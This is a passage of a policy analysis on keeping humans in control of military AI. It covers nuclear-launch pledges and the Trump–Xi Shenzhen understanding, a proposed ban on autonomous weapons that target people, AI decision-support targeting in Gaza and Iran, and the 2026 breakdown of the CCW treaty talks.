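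A second vote that day partly supports this reading. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, but Britain and France did not, so Britain and France seem more willing to discuss military AI in general than their own nuclear systems. However, the broader resolution also covered the opportunities of AI, so they may have been sincere about the need for balance.

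The American position had also hardened. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, but a year later its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

France and its partners would probably have opposed this resolution even if they had never made the pledge, since in the same statement they also explained why they could not support several other resolutions on nuclear weapons that had nothing to do with AI. Critics could still see the vote as evidence that the three governments will go no further than their narrow promise, because they repeated it while rejecting a wider one.

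The vote is also evidence that the Lima statement did not relieve pressure on the nuclear powers. A year after Lima, 118 states asked those powers for more and cited the statement as part of their case. They might have asked anyway as militaries adopted more AI, but the statement had evidently not satisfied them. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

### From nuclear decisions to "major military actions"

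The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems much wider than the one from Lima, because it does not mention nuclear weapons. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described its scope in different ways. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, AsiaOne reported, but in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

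Under the first version, a human would have to take part whenever a drone chose a target. This would come close to a general standard of human control, although a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.

The last version would change very little. It would not cover a drone that attacks one soldier or one tank, since that is hardly a major military operation. It would allow a president to order an air campaign in which autonomous weapons picked thousands of targets, because a human would have been involved in launching it. It would also allow officers to approve target lists compiled by software, however quickly they did so. Few governments would want AI to start a war by itself, so they would give up about as little by making this promise as by making the nuclear one.

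The meaning of "major" could matter most in a crisis. Suppose an automated air defence system near Taiwan shot down a crewed aircraft. Firing one missile is a small military action, but it could start a war between the United States and China. The understanding would not cover the shot if the two governments judged what was "major" by the number of weapons fired. It might if they considered the likely consequences instead, but officers would then have to predict those consequences when they switched the system on.

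The Chinese account was broader and vaguer, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This could refer to military AI, all AI or a general ideal. No written statement after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In Lima, each side had at least published the same sentence. The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more subjects than the Lima statement but gives other governments less to hold the two leaders to.

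It is also unclear whether the Lima statement led to the later understanding. The statement may have made it easier for Chinese and American officials to talk about human control. But Bessent did not mention it in the remarks that AsiaOne quoted, and a different American president had since taken office. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that American opposition helped to weaken the outcome of the CCW talks on autonomous weapons that same week. The United States evidently did not think the understanding required it to accept binding rules in those talks.

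The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September would be an obvious place to define "major", but there is no public sign that they have begun. Trump said in Shenzhen that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke.

### Wider words, few changes in practice

More states have made the promise since 2022, but its scope has not grown steadily. In 2022 it covered the information behind a nuclear decision. It narrowed to the decision itself when China joined, then widened again in Shenzhen, though nobody has written down the wider version. States without nuclear weapons made the clearest attempt to extend the promise to whole NC3 systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported that attempt.

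There is little sign that the pledges have changed how militaries use AI. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Meanwhile, AI became part of Strategic Command's daily work. The command had reasons to adopt AI regardless of any promise to keep it away from the launch decision, so its adoption is not good evidence of displacement.

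Shanahan wants American leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A government could adopt that rule without revealing secrets or waiting for a rival to do the same. Separating warning systems from launch systems would be a larger change, and other states would find it hard to verify.

So far, the pledges have demanded too little to contribute much to a general rule of human control or to limit how far one could go. States that want a general standard can quote the pledges, as the General Assembly did, but governments that have made them can still reject wider rules without contradicting themselves. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there.

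## A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

Most of the nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which few of them wanted to automate. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require more of them, because a drone that can find and kill a soldier without a pilot would be useful in a war like Ukraine's. The ban's supporters once expected it to be easy. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021), the ban would not change what most militaries did, since few of them used sensors to attack people without a human decision.

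### The Red Cross package and narrower versions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, without saying whether these should be set by law, policy or shared practice. The ICRC (2021) then recommended laws banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the laws would limit their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and their use near civilians.

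The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes broad treaty wording that would bar states from developing, making, storing, transferring or using autonomous weapons that target people. The wording covers weapons "designed or used" to do so, so a drone built to attack vehicles would become illegal once a unit set it to attack infantry. The submission also says that the principle of human control should guide the drafting even if the treaty never lists it as a requirement. The full ICRC package might therefore not include a general human control standard, although it would cover much of what such a standard would.

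The Stop Killer Robots campaign proposes both a general standard and a ban. The standard would require meaningful human control over all autonomous weapons. The ban would cover those that target people, even if they were under meaningful human control.

Others have considered the ban by itself. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) lists it as one of four options, alongside a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, detailed rules for their use, and a general principle about human judgement in war. According to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a German army paper of October 2019 went further, suggesting that a ban on "lethal" anti-personnel systems would be enough. The army's definition excluded weapons meant mainly for objects, weapons with several purposes, and weapons that apply less-lethal force to people. Article 36 supports an anti-personnel ban but objected to the paper using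 it as a reason not to restrict anything else.

### Which governments support it

It is hard to tell how many governments support this ban because the usual counts measure support for broader proposals. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and also counts those willing to negotiate on the CCW experts' rolling text, but neither figure shows how many want to ban weapons that target people. A state could back the rolling text without taking a position on the ban, since the December 2025 version asks states to restrict the types of target but does not rule out people. The ban seems never to have appeared in the rolling text, and Article 36 has complained that a paper before the talks lacked one.

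The clearest official support for a ban comes from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, rather than from any government. In November 2026 he called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, oppose a binding treaty. These states would presumably also reject a binding ban limited to weapons that target people, but their opposition to a treaty doesn't prove that they want to build such weapons.

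Some military policies already treat people differently from objects. A 2023 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. It exempted certain supervised defensive systems that attack objects, but not similar systems that attack people. Requiring a review is much weaker than a ban, since officials could approve the weapon, but the exemption suggests that even a government opposed to a treaty sees some reason for the distinction.

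### Dignity and the person who decides

The ethical argument for the ban is about who decides to kill. A soldier who sees an enemy can choose not to shoot, even when the law would allow it. The ICRC fears that killing by target profile removes this chance for restraint, and that nobody will have thought about the victim as a person. Stop Killer Robots similarly objects to turning people into data for a machine to sort.

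The drone war in Ukraine shows that human control does not guarantee restraint. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson province, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators could see whom they were attacking on live video. A supporter of the ban can reply that a court could try those operators for what they chose to do, but might struggle to find anyone responsible if a drone had picked the same victims by itself. The ICRC also thinks the comparison should be between people who choose their weapons' targets and people who use weapons without choosing the targets, rather than between machines and people.

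Dignity is a less convincing reason to draw the line at people on foot. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a tank, the crew would also die without anyone having decided to kill them. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and says only that they are "most acute" when the weapon targets people directly. The dignity argument supports a general standard better than an anti-personnel ban, so supporters of the ban need practical reasons too.

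### Surrender, wounds and sensors

The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Sensors may be poor at recognising any of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. To a sensor, this might look much like raising a weapon to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a surrender, but the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

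The problem gets worse with time, because the person who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every possible strike will be lawful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each soldier in an area has a 2 percent chance of surrendering or suffering a disabling wound in any ten minutes. A commander who assumed at launch that they would all remain lawful targets would be wrong in about 2 percent of cases after ten minutes and about 30 percent after three hours. A strict time limit would remove much of this danger without a ban, but the ICRC answers that a soldier's status can change within seconds and that no profile can list every way a wounded person might move.

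Better software could weaken part of the argument. A good vision model might detect raised hands more reliably than a tired pilot watching a blurred picture. Intent is harder to detect. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief keeps the law's protection if he means to sell them but loses it for the duration of the act if he is helping the enemy, and the two thefts could look identical on camera. Article 36 distrusts promised technical fixes in general because they reduce legal judgement to a calculation.

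Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had used only aerial drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. But people were operating those machines and could see that the soldiers were giving up. The ICRC thinks an army that sent out large numbers of drones unable to recognise surrender might break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

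A soldier may stop being a lawful target at any moment, while the tank beside them remains a military object from one hour to the next. Of the arguments for the ban, this one best explains why it should cover weapons that target people rather than objects.

### Military value after Ukraine

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. By this test, autonomous weapons that target people seemed good candidates for a ban, because armies had more obvious uses for autonomy against objects. An incoming missile may leave no time for a human decision, and a radar station is a valuable target with a distinctive signal. Autonomy had a less obvious use against infantrymen, who move slowly enough for a person to aim at.

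The war in Ukraine has made that comparison much less favourable to a ban. In early 2025 the Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Many of these drones were small and followed individual soldiers, and jamming often cut their link to the pilot. The ICRC's own 2021 list of the possible military benefits of autonomous weapons includes two that would be useful against infantry: continuing an attack after losing communications, and operating in greater numbers with fewer people.

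It is less clear how many drones in Ukraine already choose human targets. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) opens with a Ukrainian company's claim in 2023 that it had fielded a fully autonomous drone, the Saker Scout. In a paper updated in December 2025, the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as currently used against objects, not people.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Suppose a pilot picks out a soldier on the screen, the drone locks on, and jamming then cuts the link. The drone flies the last few hundred metres alone and kills the soldier. The ICRC does not consider locking on to a target enough to make a weapon autonomous. Its ban would allow this attack, because the pilot chose the soldier, but would forbid a drone that flew to a stretch of woodland and attacked whichever soldier it found.

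This exception limits the military disadvantage of the ban, since locking on solves much of the jamming problem. By 2025 both sides were also flying drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers can't block. An army would mainly lose the ability to attack at scale, which is a serious loss for a country short of soldiers, because people would have to choose every human target instead of releasing hundreds of drones to search by themselves.

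The ban is therefore probably deeper, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, than it was when Stop Killer Robots described it as no great change. It would prevent more harm than it would have in 2021, but armies also have more reason to refuse or break it. The ICRC thinks the ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons, as they did with blinding lasers, and that opportunity may already be passing.

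### Vehicles, buildings and mixed attacks

Stop Killer Robots accepts that the ban would not cover drones that attack crewed tanks, though the group would require meaningful human control over them. Smaller vehicles are harder to classify. Russian soldiers often attacked on motorcycles in 2025, and a sensor that detects a motorcycle also picks up the heat and outline of its rider. An army could say its drone was attacking a vehicle, while a critic could say the target profile plainly represented a person on a vehicle. The full ICRC package would avoid much of this dispute by limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which an ordinary motorcycle is not.

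Buildings cause a similar problem. Article 36 says that its proposed ban on targeting people does not deal with buildings or vehicles that have people inside. If troops were staying in a hotel, a drone might attack it after detecting military radio signals, and the profile would then represent an object. If the drone instead looked for the body heat of a large group of people, the profile would seem to represent people and the ban would apply, even though the same soldiers would die in either attack. Again, the full package would forbid both attacks, because a hotel is a military target only while soldiers are using it.

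Many bases and warships already have automatic guns that shoot down missiles, usually with a person supervising. If a defensive gun faced drones and infantry at the same time, the ban would let it keep firing at the drones by itself, but a person would have to decide before it fired at the infantry. Separating the two is technically possible. In 2021 the ICRC understood that sentry guns at some borders picked out people automatically but fired only when an operator authorised it, although companies were already offering versions that needed no operator.

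The arrangement could fail under pressure, since an operator with twenty drones approaching might approve every human target without looking. The gun's software would also have to recognise people to avoid shooting at them. The ICRC's wording probably allows this, because a profile used to hold fire is not a target profile, but a treaty could usefully make that clear.

A ban would be hardest to enforce on weapons that software can switch from one type of target to another. The ICRC notes that many remote-controlled weapons could start attacking autonomously after a software upgrade, or even a change in doctrine. An army might keep thousands of drones loaded with profiles of tanks and store the profile of a soldier in a file elsewhere. An inspector who opened a drone would find nothing illegal. Article 36 (2024) recommends thinking of autonomous weapons as systems or processes instead of objects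 such as landmines. If that is right, the ban would have no close equivalent to the destruction of stockpiles, the clearest achievement of the Mine Ban Treaty. Investigators would depend on software records and evidence from strikes.

The table compares the ban alone with the full ICRC package. Some entries are judgements about wording that no court has interpreted.

| Autonomous attack on | Anti-personnel ban alone | Full ICRC package |
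|---|---|---|
| A soldier on foot | Illegal | Illegal |
| A crewed tank | Probably legal | Legal within limits on time, area and supervision |
| A soldier on an ordinary motorcycle | Disputed | Illegal |
| A hotel housing troops, found by its radio signals | Probably legal | Illegal |
| Drones and infantry attacking a base together | Legal against the drones only | Legal against the drones only, within limits |

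### Whether the principle would spread

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might establish that a machine must not decide to kill a person, whether that person is on foot or in a truck. The ICRC expects the ban to "draw an important normative line". If governments used that line to demand human control over attacks on crewed vehicles and occupied buildings, the ban would be a step toward a general rule of human control.

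The same line could suggest that autonomous attacks on everything else are acceptable. That would be a poor legal inference, because new rules would add to existing humanitarian law, and an indiscriminate attack on trucks would still be illegal. But it could be quite persuasive politically, since the German army paper of 2019 already treated such a ban as sufficient.

Earlier bans are fairly discouraging for anyone who hopes the principle will spread. The ICRC itself points out that rules protecting people from particular weapons have not hindered the development of similar weapons, such as anti-vehicle mines, for use against objects. It presumably means to reassure governments that the ban would leave them plenty of military options, but a general standard would have to restrict those options.

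But governments banned blinding lasers because of the injury they cause, and anti-personnel mines because they kill civilians indiscriminately. Neither reason depended on an objection to letting a sensor make the decision to attack. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rest partly on that objection, which applies just as well when the target is a crewed tank.

Governments' reasons for the ban could therefore affect later rules. If they say that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, they will find it harder to defend autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles. If they say that sensors cannot recognise surrender, they will have a principled reason not to extend the rules beyond attacks on people on foot. The ICRC gives both reasons, and a government that wanted no further rules could accept the ban while endorsing only the second.

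The risk that the agreement becomes a ceiling also depends on which version states adopt. The full ICRC package sets limits on attacks on objects, so it could hardly imply that such attacks need none. The ban alone is easier to misuse as support for that view, and reluctant governments might also find it the easiest version to accept.

### Target lists that an officer approves

An army that obeyed the ban could still use software to find people. For example, a program could mark a figure in a surveillance drone's footage of a road as an enemy soldier, an officer could press a button to approve the target, and an armed drone could then lock on and attack. Most definitions would treat this as decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its weapons paper and covers them in a separate submission on military AI.

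The ICRC's proposed definition of an autonomous weapon partly addresses this problem. It would not count a human action as intervention if the action did not "materially affect" how the system selected or attacked its targets. If an officer approved everything within a second, those approvals might fail the test, and the system would then legally be an autonomous weapon. Someone would still have to prove that the approvals had no material effect, probably with records that only the army held.

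Reports from Gaza suggest that human approval of a target can involve little scrutiny. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on anonymous Israeli sources. One source said that automation had raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The program was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

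If the sources are right, an officer working at that speed could approve 180 people in an hour. About 18 of them would be mistakes, and checking the target's sex would miss most of these. Amoroso and colleagues expect officers to find it hard to resist the software even when they have doubts. The list is in front of them, but finding evidence against it takes effort. An officer may be blamed for wrongly overruling the software, but can blame the machine after accepting a bad recommendation. The sources also said that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

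The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought these systems into a larger conflict. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not show that people approved strikes carelessly. Fifty teams in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

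One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it remains disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

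If a person approved the Minab strike and the target was a building, an anti-personnel ban would almost certainly not have applied, whatever else the investigation finds. A general standard would at least have raised the right question, whether that person had the time and information to notice that the intelligence was out of date. It would not have guaranteed a better decision, because officers also approved strikes based on old intelligence long before they had AI.

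These armies turned to decision support because they wanted more targets faster, not because of a ban, so the cases are not examples of displacement. But they do suggest that displacement could happen quickly, because the permitted alternative already exists and officers know how to use it. If an army had a drone that already recognised people, it would only need to add an approval step.

Such displacement would not cancel all the ban's benefits. Even a hurried officer might notice a child or a white flag, and requiring approvals would limit how many drones could pursue targets at once. How much this protects people depends on how long officers have to decide and what happens to those who refuse a target. Amoroso and colleagues want training against automation bias, clear responsibility within the chain of command, and systems designed to support human judgement, preferably under a treaty.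 Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* goes further and proposes forbidding the use of AI-driven systems as "the primary basis for life and death decisions". It also proposes requiring governments to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause.

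## Whether narrow agreements drain effort from the autonomous weapons talks

Until September 2026, the CCW experts' draft on autonomous weapons required people to check targets picked by AI before a strike. American and Russian diplomats took the requirement out. In November their governments resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the CCW's members settled for something much vaguer. By then seven nuclear-armed states had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi had just reached their understanding in Shenzhen.

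One version of the ceiling argument is that narrow promises like these draw effort away from a broad treaty. They could take up the time of officials who would otherwise work on the treaty, or persuade leaders that the problem is solved. Governments could also cite them as a reason to refuse a treaty. Each of these effects should leave some trace in the record of the talks.

### From the first meetings to a draft

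According to Just Security, CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Progress was slow. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, reported that in November 2018 members agreed to talk for another year but left even less time for making decisions. It blamed a handful of countries, including the United States and Russia.

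The December 2021 review conference also failed. Russia and the United States rejected a binding agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Ministers from Austria and New Zealand had called for new international law, and Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners now thought they might need a separate process outside the CCW.

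The talks recovered in 2023, when members told the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let opponents of a treaty take part, because the result could still be a voluntary code. The Dutch chair began presenting a rolling text in 2024, and by September 2025 a group of 42 countries had said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Automated Decision Research.

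### Fifteen hours in September

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats worked through the draft for about 15 hours in a closed meeting, according to a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises that report. Besides removing the human check on targets, the two delegations cut requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that users consider ethics.

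The check on targets was probably the most important loss for anyone who wants a general human control standard. If states had later extended it to decision-support systems, it would have applied to the target lists that neither narrow rule covers.

Each of the two governments brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Neither government responded to the Post's questions. The experts still adopted the text by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

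### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

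On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia also kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings that it could not veto.

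The table shows the wording of the mandate over the course of the week. It comes from Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favours a treaty.

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", with the choice left open |
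| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Under the final version, experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Turning it into a protocol would require consensus again. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

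Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold holds both it and Russia responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was filibustering while the Americans sought a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since a delegation can work hard for an agreement while making sure it isn't binding.

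Some officials were fairly pleased with the mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could merely regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

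### How many states want a binding treaty

Automated Decision Research's figure of 130 includes every state that has expressed support since it began monitoring, whether or not the state belongs to the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly in New York voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

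That vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also resisted binding rules in Geneva, but none of the four had voted no in New York. The number of governments that support a treaty is probably closer to 100 to 130.

### Time and officials

Narrow agreements have taken up very little meeting time. The Lima statement was one sentence from a meeting between two presidents, and the Shenzhen understanding came out of a summit that also covered many other subjects. In 2026 the General Assembly's members held an exchange on military AI in Geneva, and Klare says they had planned three days for it. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants discussed nuclear command there but spent most of the discussion on conventional operations.

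Nuclear-armed states have also been active in the CCW talks. At the experts' session in March 2026, 49 countries spoke, and Automated Decision Research lists the 26 that spoke at least five times. The list includes six of the seven nuclear-armed states that have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, all except China. By the Friday morning of the final session, 53 states had spoken, and Russia, the United States and South Korea had each spoken at least ten times.

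How often a government speaks is a poor measure of its effort towards a treaty. Russia spoke more than anyone else in March and was also the treaty's most stubborn opponent. But the figures are evidence against the idea that these governments lacked the people to take part. If anything, the number of American and Russian lawyers in the room hurt the treaty's chances.

The argument is more plausible for small foreign ministries, where the same few diplomats may cover every disarmament meeting. In 2026 they could have attended two sessions of CCW experts, the review conference, the exchange on military AI, a REAIM summit and a month of talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A tired delegate might well miss a deletion at the end of a 15-hour meeting. But the meetings on military AI all covered the subject broadly, so cancelling the nuclear pledges would have freed almost none of these diplomats'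 time.

The Geneva talks are also short of time because CCW members decide by consensus how long to meet. They allotted less time to decisions after the 2018 meeting, before any government had made a nuclear pledge. The seven countries' proposal for 25 days in 2027 shows that supporters were willing to put in more work, but they could not get the others to agree on what the work was for.

This evidence can't rule out a smaller effect inside governments. A minister who has just announced a summit agreement may then assign an adviser to something other than autonomous weapons. Checking this would require interviews or internal records, and neither is public for 2026.

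### Whether leaders think the problem is solved

Support for treaty talks grew after the Lima statement of November 2024, though it should have weakened if the statement had persuaded governments that human control was taken care of. The number of states willing to negotiate on the experts' text rose by 30 in the first eight months of 2026, to 76. Of these, 70 belong to the CCW and make up a majority of its members.

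In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for negotiations to begin that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Six governments sponsored the event with the institute, the Red Cross and others. People who attend such a forum already care about the subject, so their call is weak evidence of other governments' views. The October vote is better evidence because nearly every government took part.

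Public opinion is harder to judge. In a survey published in October, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the survey, so the figure calls for some caution. The survey also doesn't measure how strongly respondents care. After 1963 many Americans presumably still disliked nuclear testing, but they stopped treating it as urgent, and a poll asking only whether they opposed testing would have missed the change.

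The leaders who oppose a treaty do not seem to think the problem is solved either. In September, Trump warned against tighter controls on AI, saying the world should not "kill the golden goose". That is an objection to regulation, not a claim that existing rules are enough.

None of this shows whether the Shenzhen understanding, which is only two weeks old, will drain effort from the talks. It is the agreement most likely to do so, because it sounds like a general standard. A minister in a third country who heard that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in military decisions could reasonably conclude that the main work was done. Signs of this in 2027 would include smaller delegations in Geneva, or governments citing Shenzhen when they drop support for a binding text.

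### The reasons governments give

The most direct evidence would be a government saying it does not need a treaty because it has already made a narrower promise. The table lists what five important governments did and the reasons on public record.

| Government | Position in late 2026 | Reason reported | Mention of a narrow agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted no in October; proposed five years on voluntary guidelines | In 2025, fear of a "global governance regime" for AI | Referred to the Trump–Xi talks on human control |
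| Russia | Voted no in October; rejected the word "negotiate" | No convincing case for new restrictions | None reported |
| China | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one | Not applicable | None reported |
| India | Not among the five states that voted no | None reported | None reported |
| Israel | Voted no in October; resisted binding rules | None reported | None reported |

The American reference to the Trump–Xi talks comes closest. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, the United States said that the two presidents had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The summary does not suggest that the Americans gave the talks as a reason for their reluctance. They may have mentioned them to show that they took the subject seriously, or to soften a refusal they had already decided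 on.

The understanding can't have caused that refusal. American diplomats had weakened the experts' draft in September, voted no in October, and proposed their five years of guidelines before Bessent announced what the presidents had agreed. But the understanding may have made the refusal less embarrassing. A government that has just promised to keep humans involved can turn down a treaty without appearing to want machines that kill by themselves.

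The American positions are somewhat in tension. In September the delegation in Geneva removed a requirement that people check targets picked by AI, and in November the president agreed that people should always take part in military decisions. The most likely explanation is that the administration does not mind the principle as long as nobody else can define it or hold American forces to it.

The Russian government has been open about giving human control less priority. In 2023, after noting that many delegations put human control first, one of its diplomats said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different," according to CIGI. Because Russia states this position openly, it has little need to use a nuclear pledge as cover.

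Some states in Geneva argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, the Guardian reported. This argument affected the text more than any narrow agreement did. By Thursday evening, the draft mandate called for a new instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

Voluntary declarations have not served as much of a substitute for a treaty lately either. The United States and Russia say they prefer guidelines to a treaty, but both refused to sign the voluntary declaration at the REAIM summit in February 2026, as did China and Israel. A government that only wanted something weaker than a treaty could have signed it. The American declaration of 2023 is a better example of a possible substitute, because Washington was then collecting signatures for a non-binding text.

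The silence about nuclear pledges is only weak evidence. Much of the bargaining took place in private, the press accounts of November don't include India's or Israel's reasons, and diplomats seldom explain their tactics. But mentioning a popular promise in public has no downside, so if governments thought nuclear pledges were a persuasive argument against a treaty, one of them would probably have made that argument by now.

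### Other explanations for the deadlock

The consensus rule allowed a few states to defeat a majority, but it does not explain why they wanted to. CCW members worked under the same rule when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 and when they adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003. The rule stops a treaty only when some government opposes it enough to use its veto.

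Military advantage is the obvious reason for a government to dislike a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed the command in early October and that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it. A government building such a command will not want a treaty to limit what it can use.

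Fear can have the same effect on governments that would prefer limits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Two rivals might both be safer without autonomous weapons, but each has a reason to build them because the worst outcome is to be the only one without them. A treaty could help both, but only if each trusted the other to keep it. South Korea and Japan, which have heavily armed neighbours, may be reluctant to accept limits for this reason.

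A state's stake in military AI does not always predict its position on a new protocol. China is investing heavily in military AI, and Ukraine depends on drones for its survival, yet the Guardian lists both among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Supporting one carried little risk while Russia was certain to block the mandate, and China defines autonomous weapons very narrowly. A vote in favour from either state is therefore weaker evidence of what it would ratify than a Russian vote against is of Russia's position.

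The war in Ukraine has probably made the deadlock worse. It has turned the country into what Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* calls a "grim laboratory" for weapons with growing autonomy, so armies have more reason to want them. The war has also badly damaged relations between Russia and the European Union, and the dispute over whether the EU could speak in Geneva took up time at a five-day conference. But Russia was already obstructing the talks in 2018 and 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

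Changes of government explain part of the American record. After Trump replaced Biden, the United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. But its position on a binding treaty has hardly changed. The first Trump administration resisted one in 2018, and the Biden administration rejected one in 2021. The second Trump administration has been more hostile to everything short of a treaty, including voluntary declarations and the wording of an expert text.

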